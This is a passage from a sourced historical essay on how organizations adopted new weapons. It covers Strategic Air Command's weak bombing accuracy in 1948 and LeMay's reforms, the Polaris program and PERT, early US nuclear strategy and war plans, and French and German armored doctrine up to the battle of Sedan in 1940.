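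### The bombers in 1948

During the Berlin blockade, the air force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, began to doubt that Strategic Air Command (SAC) was ready for war and asked the aviator Charles Lindbergh to investigate. According to *Bomber* (Meilinger, 2012), Lindbergh flew more than 100 hours with SAC's crews. In September 1948 he reported that the average SAC pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot, that crews worked badly together and had too many accidents, and that their training flights didn't resemble war. Paul Tibbets, the 509th's wartime commander, inspected SAC's headquarters and concluded that nobody there knew what they were doing.

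Much of the trouble came from one training scheme. SAC's commander, George Kenney, was often away giving speeches and left his deputy, Clements McMullen, in charge. McMullen was short of people, so he ordered fliers to learn each other's jobs. A pilot also had to train as a navigator, bombardier, flight engineer and radar operator, which would take about four years. The crews got worse at their own jobs, and SAC's official history concluded that the scheme "almost destroyed all proficiency" in the combat units.

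Easy practice hid the weaknesses of Strategic Air Command (SAC). Crews seldom bombed from above 15,000 feet, although in war they would fly much higher, and they aimed at reflectors that showed up clearly on radar. Meilinger thinks commanders did this to get better scores. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) gives a more innocent reason for the low flying: high altitude strained the engines and froze unprotected equipment. About a third of the B-29s were out of action at any time. SAC planned to send 180 bombers on a mock attack on New York in May 1947, but only 101 reached the city.

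Vandenberg dismissed Kenney on September 21, 1948, and scrapped the cross-training the same day. Curtis LeMay took over in October. He thought his crews didn't know how bad they were, so in January 1949 he ordered every bomber that could fly to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night, from high altitude and by radar. SAC had never used Dayton as a practice target. The average miss was 10,900 feet, or about two miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bombing With the Beam*. One group scheduled 15 B-36s, the largest American bombers. Six aborted, and three more reached the target but failed to "drop" because their radar broke down.

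LeMay's own account is harsher. In an interview quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he recalled that "not one airplane, not one crew" completed the mission as briefed. Meilinger points out that the official history is slightly less damning, since its figures leave six B-36s in that one group that may have done roughly what they were supposed to do. LeMay's account also favors LeMay, who fixed the problem, and the official history has a similar bias. Moody notes that SAC's historians compiled the 1948 volume after LeMay took command, when they could be frank about the previous regime.

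Kenney left LeMay a stronger force than LeMay's admirers suggest. SAC had six trained atomic crews in January 1948 and seventy by the end of September. By then it had also held its first bombing competition, formed its first two tanker squadrons and agreed to train a few elite crews in each group. LeMay made this kind of preparation the command's main business.

### LeMay's remedies

LeMay began by measuring performance honestly. In radar bomb scoring, a bomber made a run at an American city without dropping anything. A team on the ground tracked the plane by radar, measured the wind and worked out where a bomb would have landed. Strategic Air Command (SAC) scored 888 of these runs in 1946 and 43,722 in 1950. LeMay banned radar reflectors and kept changing the targets, altitudes and directions of approach so that crews couldn't memorize a course.

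Crews also practiced on the ground, with trainers that imitated the radar picture of a city. To learn how to make these pictures, the staff compared aerial photographs and thousands of radar images of Baltimore, which they thought looked most like a European city. They then made similar pictures of Soviet targets, partly from photographs the Germans had taken during the war.

Inspections tested whole bases. A team would land without warning and tell the commander to assume that war had broken out and to carry out his part of the war plan. The inspectors looked at the flying, the bombing, the share of planes fit to fly and the base's ability to keep going for several days. LeMay expected a score of at least 90 percent. In 1949 three wings reached it, six came out as fair and two as deficient. (A wing was a base's combat planes together with the units that supported them.)

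LeMay couldn't make every crew excellent quickly, but SAC had so few bombs that it needed only some excellent crews. In June 1949 he opened a Lead Crew School in New Mexico, to which each wing sent three crews at a time. They trained together and learned one standard set of procedures, because SAC's analysts had found that crews and instructors were using too many different ones. Half of the first class failed to graduate, partly because radars kept breaking down and partly because some commanders had sent whichever crews were free. After eight classes, bombing scores at the school had improved by more than half. By the spring of 1950 SAC had about 80 lead crews, and each was studying its own aiming point in the Soviet Union.

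To reward good crews and hold them together, LeMay persuaded Vandenberg to let him promote people on the spot. According to Hopkins (1976), in *The Development of Strategic Air Command, 1946-1976*, he began in December 1949 by making 237 first lieutenants temporary captains. If a crew failed a check flight, all its members lost their promotions. The rest of the air force resented the system. Changing who gets promoted is a remedy from the blitzkrieg model, and the nuclear model implies that a bomber force shouldn't have needed it.

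Aerial refueling extended the range of SAC's bombers, most of which still depended on overseas bases that Soviet bombers could also reach. In the early British method, a tanker trailed a hose, the bomber caught it with a hook, and the fuel ran down by gravity. In March 1949 a B-50, an improved B-29, flew around the world nonstop in 94 hours, refueling four times. Boeing then developed a rigid telescoping pipe with a pump, which SAC began to receive in September 1950. By Hopkins's figures, SAC had 67 tankers at the end of 1949 and 208 two years later. These propeller-driven tankers couldn't keep up with the jet bombers that followed, so the air force had to buy hundreds of jet tankers as well.

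The last remedy was alert duty. Meilinger (2014), in *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command*, dates it to late 1956, when the prospect of Soviet ballistic missiles meant an attack might come with only minutes of warning. Some bombers and tankers stood ready at all times. When the klaxon sounded, crews ran to their planes without knowing whether it was a drill. Sometimes they took off, refueled and flew toward their targets before they were recalled. By 1960 about a third of the bombers were on ground alert. Deaile (2015), in *The SAC Mentality*, traces the culture behind this to LeMay's first three years in command, long before alert duty began.

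### How good was SAC by 1950?

Strategic Air Command (1950) told a conference of air force commanders in Puerto Rico that April that it could drop about 70 atomic bombs on the sixth day of a war. A year earlier, it could have dropped about 20 on the ninth day. The average error on a crew's first scored run at a target had fallen from about 5,000 feet in January 1949 to 2,500 feet in February 1950. Time magazine overstated the improvement in accuracy later that year, putting it at 500 percent. SAC estimated that a bomb was lethal out to about 5,000 feet, so crews with the new average error could destroy most targets, which they could not have done with the error at Dayton.

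The briefing then turned to what SAC called its soft spots:

- It had good enough target information for only 60 of the 123 places it was supposed to bomb.
- Three of its eight planned British bases had runways that were too short.
- If a B-36 landed in Alaska at below minus 30 degrees, its crew probably couldn't start it again.
- SAC had no long-range fighters to protect the bombers where they would have to fly in daylight.
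- It had only a little over half the electronics repairmen it needed.

Money solved many of these problems. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Congress paid for a much larger force. SAC grew from about 71,000 people at the end of 1949 to about 145,000 two years later and nearly 224,000 when LeMay left in 1957, compared with the roughly 1,800 the 509th had needed. SAC also received a third of the air force's budget.

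Growth and better training couldn't fix SAC's vulnerability to attack. LeMay told the conference that he didn't believe he could absorb an atomic attack on his bases and still carry out his mission. SAC was becoming good at striking first, but it was not yet a second-strike force, one that could survive an attack and strike back. Alert duty, tankers and extra bases later helped, but the bombers still sat on airfields that the Soviet Union could locate, and they would survive only if they got enough warning to take off.

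### Polaris

A submarine is much harder to find. In late 1955 the navy created the Special Projects Office, under Rear Admiral William Raborn, to put ballistic missiles to sea. At first the office had to share the army's Jupiter, which burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, and nobody wanted to handle liquid oxygen inside a submarine. Solid fuel was far safer, could stay in the missile for months and be lit within minutes, but it gave less thrust for its weight. A solid-fuel Jupiter would have weighed about 80 tons, and even a very large submarine could have carried only four.

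A lighter warhead made a smaller missile possible. At a summer study for the navy in 1956, the physicist Edward Teller argued against designing a 1960s missile around a 1950s warhead, because he expected the weapons laboratories to have a much lighter one in time. The Atomic Energy Commission broadly agreed, and in December the navy left the Jupiter program. Chemists had also found that adding a large amount of powdered aluminum made solid fuel more powerful. The resulting missile, Polaris, weighed about 14 tons, and a submarine could carry sixteen. The office had gambled on a warhead that didn't exist yet, much as the Army Air Forces had modified B-29s before the atomic bomb was built.

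After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the navy moved its target date from 1963 to 1960. This left no time to develop the missile, launcher, navigation system and submarine one after another, so the office developed them in parallel and paid for rival versions of some of the riskiest parts. Sperry and Autonetics both worked on navigation, which was critical because a crew that has spent weeks underwater can't aim a missile accurately unless it knows where it is. Early in 1958, before any Polaris test missile had flown, a Connecticut shipyard took an attack submarine it was already building and added a 130-foot section for missile tubes. The office accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles for the first version instead of the 1,500 it wanted.

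Polaris changed how the navy used its sailors, too. A nuclear reactor can run for years, but a crew is worn out after a couple of months underwater. The navy therefore gave each submarine two crews, called Blue and Gold. One took the boat on patrol for about two months while the other rested and trained ashore, and they swapped after a short refit. This kept each submarine at sea for much more of the year, but it doubled the number of highly trained sailors needed. The navy also had to build a training system for them and, from 1961, station a repair ship in Scotland so that the boats didn't have to cross the Atlantic between patrols.

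The USS *George Washington* left Charleston, South Carolina, on November 15, 1960, with sixteen missiles, and stayed underwater for 66 days. By 1967 the navy had 41 missile submarines. The early ones were less dependable than they looked, because a safety device in many of their warheads could fail to release, which would have kept the warheads from exploding. Engineers discovered the defect in the mid-1960s.

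### Did good management build Polaris?

Polaris made a planning method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) famous. Planners drew a network of all the tasks in the program and asked for three estimates of how long each would take: optimistic (*a*), most likely (*m*) and pessimistic (*b*). The expected time was (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, so a task with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks counted as 7. A computer then found the longest chain of tasks, which determined the earliest possible finishing date. *How PERT Transformed Project Management*, published by Booz Allen, the consulting firm that helped invent the method, describes a program with about a quarter of a million components to track and far too many collaborators to manage by ordinary means.

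Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to a different conclusion. According to the publisher's summary of his book, *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972), PERT was "as much a device to protect the program" from outside interference as a way to run it. In a passage that Laufer and Jeffrey (2014) quote from the book, Sapolsky writes that it did not matter whether the parts of the management system worked or even existed, as long as certain people believed for a while that they did. The computers and colored charts impressed outsiders, kept the auditors away and helped the office win disputes over funding. Laufer and Jeffrey also cite two later scholars, Davies and Hobday, who hold that the office did not use PERT to build Polaris. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, argues that Sapolsky's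 study deserves more credit than it gets.

Organization still mattered. Sapolsky called Polaris a successful public bureaucracy. According to a review in *DARJ Reading List* (2011), he credited its supporters' political skill, including the way they set it apart from competing programs. A rival would have gained very little by copying the program's management charts. An office that has to defend every change to an auditor can't easily drop one missile for another or pay two companies for the same part.

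Polaris probably also benefited from belonging to a new office with no bombers to protect. LeMay consistently put ballistic missiles last among SAC's funding priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and wanted the money for weapons that would help his bombers reach their targets. He had spent years making SAC very good at one way of delivering bombs, so adoption-capacity theory would predict his resistance.

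### Fifteen years, or five?

By the measures set out at the start, the bomb's first effective use took three weeks, but a dependable second-strike force took about fifteen years. The nuclear model is badly wrong about how long it took to build that force.

But the organizing was easier than a fifteen-year delay suggests. The United States had no need to survive a Soviet atomic attack until the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, and in 1950 LeMay expected the danger to become serious only around 1952. Much of the remaining delay was spent on invention, which the nuclear model already allows to be slow. Light hydrogen warheads, better solid fuel and nuclear submarines did not exist in 1945. Once they were within reach, the Special Projects Office needed only five years to combine them in a working system.

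The Strategic Air Command (SAC) is better evidence against Horowitz's view that nuclear weapons demand little organizational change. In 1948 it had a working bomb and a working airplane, but its crews couldn't have been relied on to hit a city at night. It then halved its bombing error in about a year, mostly with the planes and radars it already had. SAC's analysts had concluded that really good radar was still some way off, so improvement would have to come mainly from people and technique.

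Horowitz could reply that a state can benefit from even a poor nuclear force, because it may still deter. For example, the B-29s that Truman sent to Britain in 1948 couldn't carry atomic bombs. Carl Spaatz, who had just retired as head of the air force, wrote in *Newsweek* that a group of B-29s with atomic bombs was as potent as 79,200 ordinary bombers. LeMay, who then commanded the air force in Europe, later said that the bombers sent to his theater couldn't do much. Yet in March 1949 Winston Churchill declared that without the American bomb, Europe would already have fallen to communism.

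Churchill had no special knowledge of what Stalin was thinking, but the reply is partly convincing. Spies could tell Moscow roughly how many bombs there were, but it was much harder to find out how badly the crews aimed. Even Vandenberg had to send Lindbergh to learn how weak SAC was. Also, a bomb that missed its target factory by two miles might still land on a large city, so Soviet leaders had reason to fear even the SAC of 1948.

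However, this works best when only one side has the bomb. As Soviet forces gained the ability to hit American airfields, a force that couldn't survive an attack became a tempting target. Its vulnerability also gave American commanders a reason to use it before they lost it. In April 1950 LeMay asked the air force's leaders to reconsider any policy that required the United States to take the first atomic blow.

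## How long did it take to work out a strategy for nuclear weapons?

Within about six months of Hiroshima, Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale University, concluded that a country needed its atomic bombs mainly so that it could strike back. He argued this in 1946, but in 1950 LeMay still didn't want to wait for a Soviet attack, because his bombers might not survive it. American leaders didn't conclude until 1963 that striking first would no longer help them, and even then their war plans changed very little.

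Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* recounts that Brodie gave up studying sea power within days of the attack on Hiroshima and started a book on atomic weapons. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues dated their draft, *Atomic Power and World Order*, February 15, 1946. In his best-known chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie argued that a country that has to fear retaliation can't gain from attacking. Even if it won, it would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history. A good chance of retaliation, or just a belief in that chance, would be enough to deter an attack. The United States therefore had to make sure above all that it could retaliate. The chief purpose of its military had been to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

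Brodie thought the most dangerous situation would arise if military leaders failed to adjust their thinking to the bomb. He gave the example of the French General Staff, which had not adjusted in time to the warfare of 1940. So one of the first nuclear strategists was already worried about the kind of failure that the blitzkrieg model describes.

### Plans from the last war

The early war plans owed much more to the bombing of Germany and Japan than to Brodie. The historian David Rosenberg, who wrote a leading account of American nuclear planning, *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), describes them in a paper in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). Planners had few bombs and wanted the most damage from each, so they aimed at Soviet cities and their industry. In the spring of 1948 Truman rejected the Joint Chiefs' first atomic war plan and ordered one without atomic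 bombs, but Forrestal later reversed the order. The policy paper Truman endorsed that September began as an attempt to settle when and how to use the bomb, but its drafters adopted an air force argument against limiting the military's options.

The resulting plan, code-named TROJAN, opened with about thirty days of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. Rosenberg writes that it called for 133 bombs, although the United States had only 50 in 1948 by the official count. In October Forrestal asked what such an attack would achieve. The Joint Chiefs gave the question to two officers from each service, led by an air force general, Hubert Harmon. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But they concluded that it would not make the Soviet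 Union surrender. They expected most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight, and thought the army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East until it ran short of fuel.

These estimates rested on optimistic assumptions about the bombers. Harmon and his colleagues had instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target, and they assumed that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. In the test over Dayton that January, SAC's average miss was more than three times that distance.

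Despite its doubts, the committee urged the government to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible. It called the advantages of early use "transcending" because no other weapon could do serious damage so quickly. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the findings but added that the oil industry would lose more than the average and that the psychological conclusions were only informed opinion.

The next plan, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, still looked like the Second World War. As Holloway describes it, the Western allies would lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union and eventually fight their way back onto the continent. Soviet planners seem to have expected much the same war, and neither side thought the atomic bomb alone would win it.

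### Making the threat believable

Massive retaliation was mainly a response to the cost of preparing for such a war. The American defense budget tripled between 1950 and 1953, and the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, thought the spending was damaging the economy. His government decided to rely on nuclear weapons instead of matching Soviet armies. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would depend on its capacity to retaliate instantly, "by means and at places of our own choosing."

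Critics quickly saw that if the Soviet Union or China made a small attack, the United States would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a general war. The threat would also become harder to believe as the Soviet Union gained more bombs. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already proposed using nuclear weapons in stages, starting with the enemy's forces in the field. Eisenhower preferred to leave the policy vague. He believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely the Soviet Union was to start one.

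Massive retaliation also assumed that the bombers would survive to retaliate. In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mostly by the air force, led a study of SAC's bases. It recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the exposed overseas airfields mainly to refuel them.

Wohlstetter drew a more general lesson in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), arguing that deterrence depends on how many weapons are left after a surprise attack. Most commentators believed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles would be foolish to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving a surprise attack at about one in a million, even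 if they stood at ten separate bases in extremely strong shelters.

He listed six hurdles that a second-strike force had to clear. It had to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. If a bomber had an independent 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five, it would have only a 33 percent chance of clearing them all.

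Wohlstetter was right that deterrence takes work, but he was probably too gloomy about the early 1960s. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles. According to Holloway, it had 36 intercontinental missiles in 1962, and the United States had 203.

A government that can retaliate still has to convince its enemy that it would. The economist Thomas Schelling, who also worked with RAND, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. If an army burns the bridge behind it, the enemy knows the army can't retreat and has to expect a fight. A government can't plausibly promise to let its own country be destroyed over one city, but it can take steps that might escalate out of its control, leaving its opponent to decide whether to run the risk.

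Schelling also explained how enemies might keep a war limited without negotiating. They need a limit that both can recognize, such as a river, a border or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. He worried that two frightened countries might each attack only because they expected the other to. A force that can survive an attack reduces this danger, so a country can benefit when its enemy's missiles are well protected.

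Politicians had worked out some of this in practice before Schelling published it. Both sides in the Korean War avoided a wider war, and one of the limits they kept to was treating the bomb as different from other weapons. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for Berlin. Eisenhower consistently said that a war in Europe could not stay conventional, which took away much of the Soviet army's advantage around the city, and Khrushchev dropped the deadline.

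### Choosing the targets

The theorists had much less influence on the people who chose targets. According to Rosenberg, the target list grew mostly for practical reasons. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave first priority to Soviet forces that could deliver atomic bombs, so every airfield that intelligence officers found became a possible target. By 1955 they had found about 960 airfields. SAC planned to hit all its targets at once, to swamp the Soviet air defenses. It adopted this method when it had few bombers and kept it after it had more than a thousand. The Joint Chiefs' priorities then made little difference, because SAC would attack everything on the list.

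The army and navy objected that this required too many weapons. In 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the navy proposed a force just large enough to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet cities, and said 45 Polaris submarines could provide nearly all of it. This was nearer to Brodie's idea, though it also favored the navy's own weapon. Eisenhower shared some of the army and navy's concerns, but Rosenberg concludes that he couldn't change the outcome.

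By then several commands had nuclear weapons and were often planning to bomb the same places. In August 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, set up a joint staff at SAC's headquarters, under SAC's commander, to write a single plan. The staff finished the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, in December, and it took effect in 1961. Given enough warning, the United States would send 2,244 bombers and missiles with 3,267 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The estimated death toll in the Soviet Union and China was 285 million. That estimate was probably too low, because the planners paid little attention to deaths from fire.

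Documents that the National Security Archive obtained show that the planners' standards called for three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki, where the United States had used a single 22-kiloton bomb. (A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tons of TNT.) The head of the Marine Corps complained that the plan treated all communist countries alike, whether or not they were fighting the United States. Eisenhower said that the first report he received on it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me." Rosenberg calls SIOP-62 a technical triumph but compares it to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's notoriously inflexible war plan for 1914.

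### McNamara's revisions

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in January 1961, wanted to give the president more choices. RAND analysts had suggested attacking Soviet nuclear forces first and sparing the cities, hoping the Soviet Union would spare American cities in return. McNamara's revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 with five options. The president could limit an attack to nuclear forces, add other military targets, or add cities as well. He could also spare China, the Soviet Union's European allies or the government in Moscow, which would be needed to negotiate an end to the war. But every option used thousands of weapons, and one insider called them five choices for massive retaliation.

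The equipment for anything more precise did not exist. Until the mid-1970s, retargeting the whole force of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based missiles, could take 90 days. Strategic Air Command (SAC) also doubted that its communications would survive long enough to direct a reserve force after the first exchange.

In June 1962 Kennedy also ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks, later called permissive action links, kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code. By 1958 military planners had allotted NATO's commanders more than 3,500 nuclear weapons, and allied crews were to deliver some of the American weapons in Europe. Before the locks, guards and procedures were the main protection against unauthorized use. The locks couldn't solve every problem of control, because Eisenhower had given senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons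 in some emergencies. That permission apparently remained in force until at least 1964.

In September 1963 Kennedy asked Leon Johnson, an air force general who ran the government's studies of nuclear war, whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. Johnson said they would. McNamara then began to judge the size of the force by "assured destruction", the ability to destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the population of its large cities after absorbing an attack. This finally quantified Brodie's idea, but McNamara used it mainly to resist requests for more weapons and left the attack options much as they were.

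Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that every estimate of how many bombers and missiles were needed to deter the Soviet Union was arbitrary, because people could stretch the idea of deterrence to justify whatever they wanted to buy. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

### Did the delay matter?

By the third of the four measures, a settled doctrine took almost twenty years, if it came at all. SAC had agreed on its methods by the early 1950s, but the services went on arguing about what those methods were for, and the government had no detailed policy on how to use nuclear weapons until 1974. The nuclear model predicts that doctrine will settle quickly, so it is wrong on this measure. Brodie had the main idea in 1946, but it took much longer to build forces that fitted the idea and to get a powerful organization to plan around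 it, as the blitzkrieg model would predict.

The lag was probably dangerous. During the 1950s each side could hope to greatly reduce the damage it suffered by striking first, and each feared that the other would. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy's aides studied a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces. They estimated that if those forces were already on alert, retaliation could kill more than 100 million people in the United States and Western Europe. A year later, two months before the Cuban Missile Crisis, an officer was explaining the stages of a possible war over Berlin when Kennedy remarked that in a European war "we will have no choice but to use nuclear weapons."

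But the bomb influenced politics long before anyone settled the doctrine. In the 1940s it made Stalin more careful about war and the Americans more willing to promise to defend Western Europe. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s American, Soviet and British leaders all understood that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and each knew that the others understood it. They had learned this mainly from the hydrogen bomb tests and from one another at the 1955 Geneva summit, before Wohlstetter or Schelling published their main works on the subject. Brodie had pointed out that even a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter.

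Having nuclear weapons probably did more than doctrine to prevent a war, though luck may have helped too. Doctrine would have mattered a great deal if a war had started anyway, because SIOP-62, the American nuclear war plan, could have turned a fight over Berlin into the destruction of China. The United States could keep a bad plan for so long because it never had to carry it out.

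## Why did Germany gain more from tanks than France did in 1940?

Unlike the atomic bomb, tanks did little for an army that used them badly. In May 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and its best ones had thicker armor and bigger guns. Germany still broke through in less than a week and won in six weeks. This is the standard argument for the blitzkrieg model, and most of it is correct, although Germany was also very lucky and its advantage lasted only two or three years.

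### Tanks, guns and radios

*De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (Doughty, 1974) counts 2,431 French tanks and 2,439 German ones on the western front. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* gives France more than 3,200. Germany had no significant lead by either count.

About 1,500 of the German tanks were light Panzer Is and IIs. The newer Panzer III had 30 millimeters of frontal armor and a 37-millimeter gun, while the French B1 bis had 60 millimeters of armor, a 47-millimeter gun in the turret and a 75-millimeter gun in the hull. But French tanks were awkward in a fast-moving battle. In the B1 bis, one man had to command the tank and fire the turret gun. The most common French tank, the Renault R35, was not much faster than a soldier on foot, because the army had ordered it to accompany infantry. German tanks therefore had some technical advantages, but the French had chosen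 tanks to suit the way they meant to fight.

Radios were a similar case. France could build them, but between 1923 and 1939 its army spent only 0.15 percent of its budget on communications equipment, according to Campbell and McIntyre in *A Policy of Defeat*. French regulations told units to use radio only when they had no other means, because the enemy might listen in. The German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French army, according to a 2006 book review on HistoryNet.

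The largest difference was in how the two armies grouped their tanks. Doughty writes that Germany put its ten armored (panzer) divisions into one armored group, two separate corps and one separate division. France scattered three armored divisions, three mechanized divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies. *The Battle of Stonne-Oches*, on the French government's history site Chemins de mémoire, gives a total of about 1,000 tanks for General Heinz Guderian's three panzer divisions at Sedan, where the decisive attack came. The first French division to be attacked there was made up of reservists.

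France built the right kind of unit first. In 1934 it formed a light mechanized division of tanks, truck-borne infantry and towed guns, much like the panzer divisions that Germany set up the next year. But the French army gave such divisions the cavalry's old jobs of scouting and screening. It created its first heavy armored division only in October 1939, a month into the war, and didn't issue a manual for large armored units until March 1940. According to Chemins de mémoire's *The Battle of Montcornet*, the fourth heavy division, under Colonel Charles de Gaulle, dated from May 10, 1940, the day the Germans attacked.

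Most of the German army was no more modern than the French. Only 16 of its 103 divisions were fully motorized, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and an ordinary infantry division needed 4,000 to 6,000 horses to bring up its supplies.

### How the Germans fought

A German armored attack began on a narrow stretch of front. Aircraft and artillery pinned down the defenders while infantry and engineers opened a gap, and a panzer division drove through it. The division had its own infantry, artillery, engineers and antitank guns, so when the tanks came to a blown bridge or a line of enemy guns, troops who could deal with them were close behind. The leading units went around strongpoints and headed for headquarters and supply lines. Slower infantry divisions followed and dealt with the strongpoints they had bypassed. Commanders traveled near the front and used radio to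 redirect their units as the battle changed.

This depended on a way of giving orders, later called *Auftragstaktik*, in which a commander briefly told his subordinates what he wanted done and let them decide how to do it. The HistoryNet review traces the custom to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who taught that no plan survives contact with the enemy's main force. It also reports that German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while French ones rarely took less than two or three days. But Passmore (2026), in *Au contact. French tactics in the Maginot Line advance posts*, cites the historian Marco Sigg, who argues that the custom often gave generals such as Guderian and Erwin Rommel an excuse for disobeying their superiors.

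Much of the German method came from the First World War. In 1918 the Germans sent small groups of specially trained infantry through weak points in the Allied lines, leaving the strong ones for later. The infantry broke through, but on foot they couldn't advance far or fast enough to exploit the breakthroughs. After the war General Hans von Seeckt, who headed the army, had at least 57 committees study the war, including the defeats. Campbell and McIntyre contrast this with the French army, which mainly studied a few battles it had won in 1918. By the time tanks became fast and reliable, the Germans already knew they wanted to use them to exploit breakthroughs.

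The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have tanks, so its officers watched British maneuvers and practiced secretly at a school in Kazan, in the Soviet Union. Even after beating Poland in September 1939, the army's leaders judged their own infantry to be far below the standard of 1914, according to *The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988). They spent the winter retraining it and converted four weaker mechanized divisions into full panzer divisions, bringing the total to ten.

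### The methodical battle

The French doctrine was called *bataille conduite*, or methodical battle. Campbell and McIntyre, drawing on Doughty's later work, describe units moving between lines on a map on a strict timetable, while senior headquarters controlled the supporting artillery. An attack advanced a short way, then stopped while the guns caught up. In defense, the army would hold a continuous front and seal any breach before counterattacking. Telephones and couriers were good enough for this because nobody expected to need quick answers.

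France had understandable reasons for this plan. It had lost over 4 percent of its population in World War I, and it expected to win the next war slowly, with British help. It also relied on conscripts, who served only one year from 1928 and two from 1935, and its generals doubted that such men could attack without close supervision. History of War's review of Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster* concludes that a clear and well-understood doctrine is worthless if it is wrong.

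Politics made the doctrine harder to change. In 1934 de Gaulle published a book calling for six armored divisions manned by 100,000 professional soldiers. Many French politicians, especially on the left, believed that a republic should rely on citizen soldiers for its defense, and that a professional army might start a war or overthrow the government. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, later said that the armored units had tempted him but that he was a "resolute adversary" of the professional army. Every war minister between 1932 and May 1940 opposed the scheme, as did the top generals, who also thought antitank guns would stop tanks as machine guns had stopped infantry. Doughty concludes that by tying tanks to professional soldiers, de Gaulle made it much harder for France to get large armored forces in time.

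Passmore warns against portraying the French as too uniform. Their officers had argued since before 1914 about how much to trust small units, and the 1936 manual allowed somewhat more initiative. In the winter of 1939–40, at least 1,385 French soldiers died in patrol fighting in front of the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications, and the army began to accept elite units and give small groups more freedom. The French army could learn, but it had only eight months to do so between the start of the war and the German invasion.

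### Sedan, May 12–15

When Germany attacked on May 10, the best French and British forces moved into Belgium to meet what they thought was the main offensive. Farther south, Guderian's corps drove through the Ardennes, wooded hills that the French thought unsuitable for a large armored attack.

Traffic jams nearly stopped the German drive. Rothbrust describes infantry divisions straying onto the roads reserved for tanks, and jams that stretched back into Germany. General Ewald von Kleist, Guderian's superior, threatened unauthorized road users with punishments up to death. At Bodange, in Belgium, a single company of defenders held up the leading panzer division for more than five hours. The company never got its order to withdraw, because German troops who had landed behind it in light aircraft had cut the telephone lines and blocked the messengers.

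Guderian reached the Meuse at Sedan on May 12. That night some of Rommel's men crossed the river farther north, and the French corps commander there did not learn of it until seven the next morning, according to Weapons and Warfare.

On May 13 German aircraft bombed the French positions at Sedan for hours, destroying little but wearing down the reservists. That afternoon German infantry and engineers carried assault boats to the river under fire. Only one of the six main crossings succeeded immediately. French artillery destroyed most of the 2nd Panzer Division's boats, and both of the division's attempts failed. Only two squads of the 10th Panzer Division got across, one of them led by an engineer sergeant, and they won a small foothold. The 1st Panzer Division did best, with its infantry regiment under Lieutenant Colonel Hermann Balck more than three miles beyond the river by 10 p.m.

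According to Weapons and Warfare, engineers had a bridge ready at about eleven, but the first tank regiment didn't finish crossing until around eight the next morning. Infantry, engineers and aircraft had opened the gap in the French front before the tanks could use it.

The French had a good chance to close the German breach. At 7 p.m. on May 13, General Lafontaine of the 55th Infantry Division received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack. Weapons and Warfare reports that he gave the order to attack nine hours later. By the time his troops attacked, German tanks were coming over the bridge.

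Guderian then took a large risk by turning west on May 14 with two of his divisions, leaving the 10th Panzer Division and one infantry regiment to guard the bridgehead. Allied aircraft attacked the bridge, but it survived, and German antiaircraft guns shot down more than 100 of the planes, according to Weapons and Warfare. To the south, the French were gathering two reinforced corps, including an armored division, for a counterattack. They would have badly outnumbered the force Guderian had left behind. Weapons and Warfare calls this the only counterattack France attempted on such a scale during the campaign. It was delayed until the next day and didn't dislodge the Germans.

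On May 15, at Chagny, most of the 1st Panzer Division's tanks went ahead without their infantry, against the Germans' own rules. One French rifle company, with some horse cavalry and a few antitank guns, turned them back. The tanks got through only after Balck's infantry fought its way around to threaten the defenders' rear.

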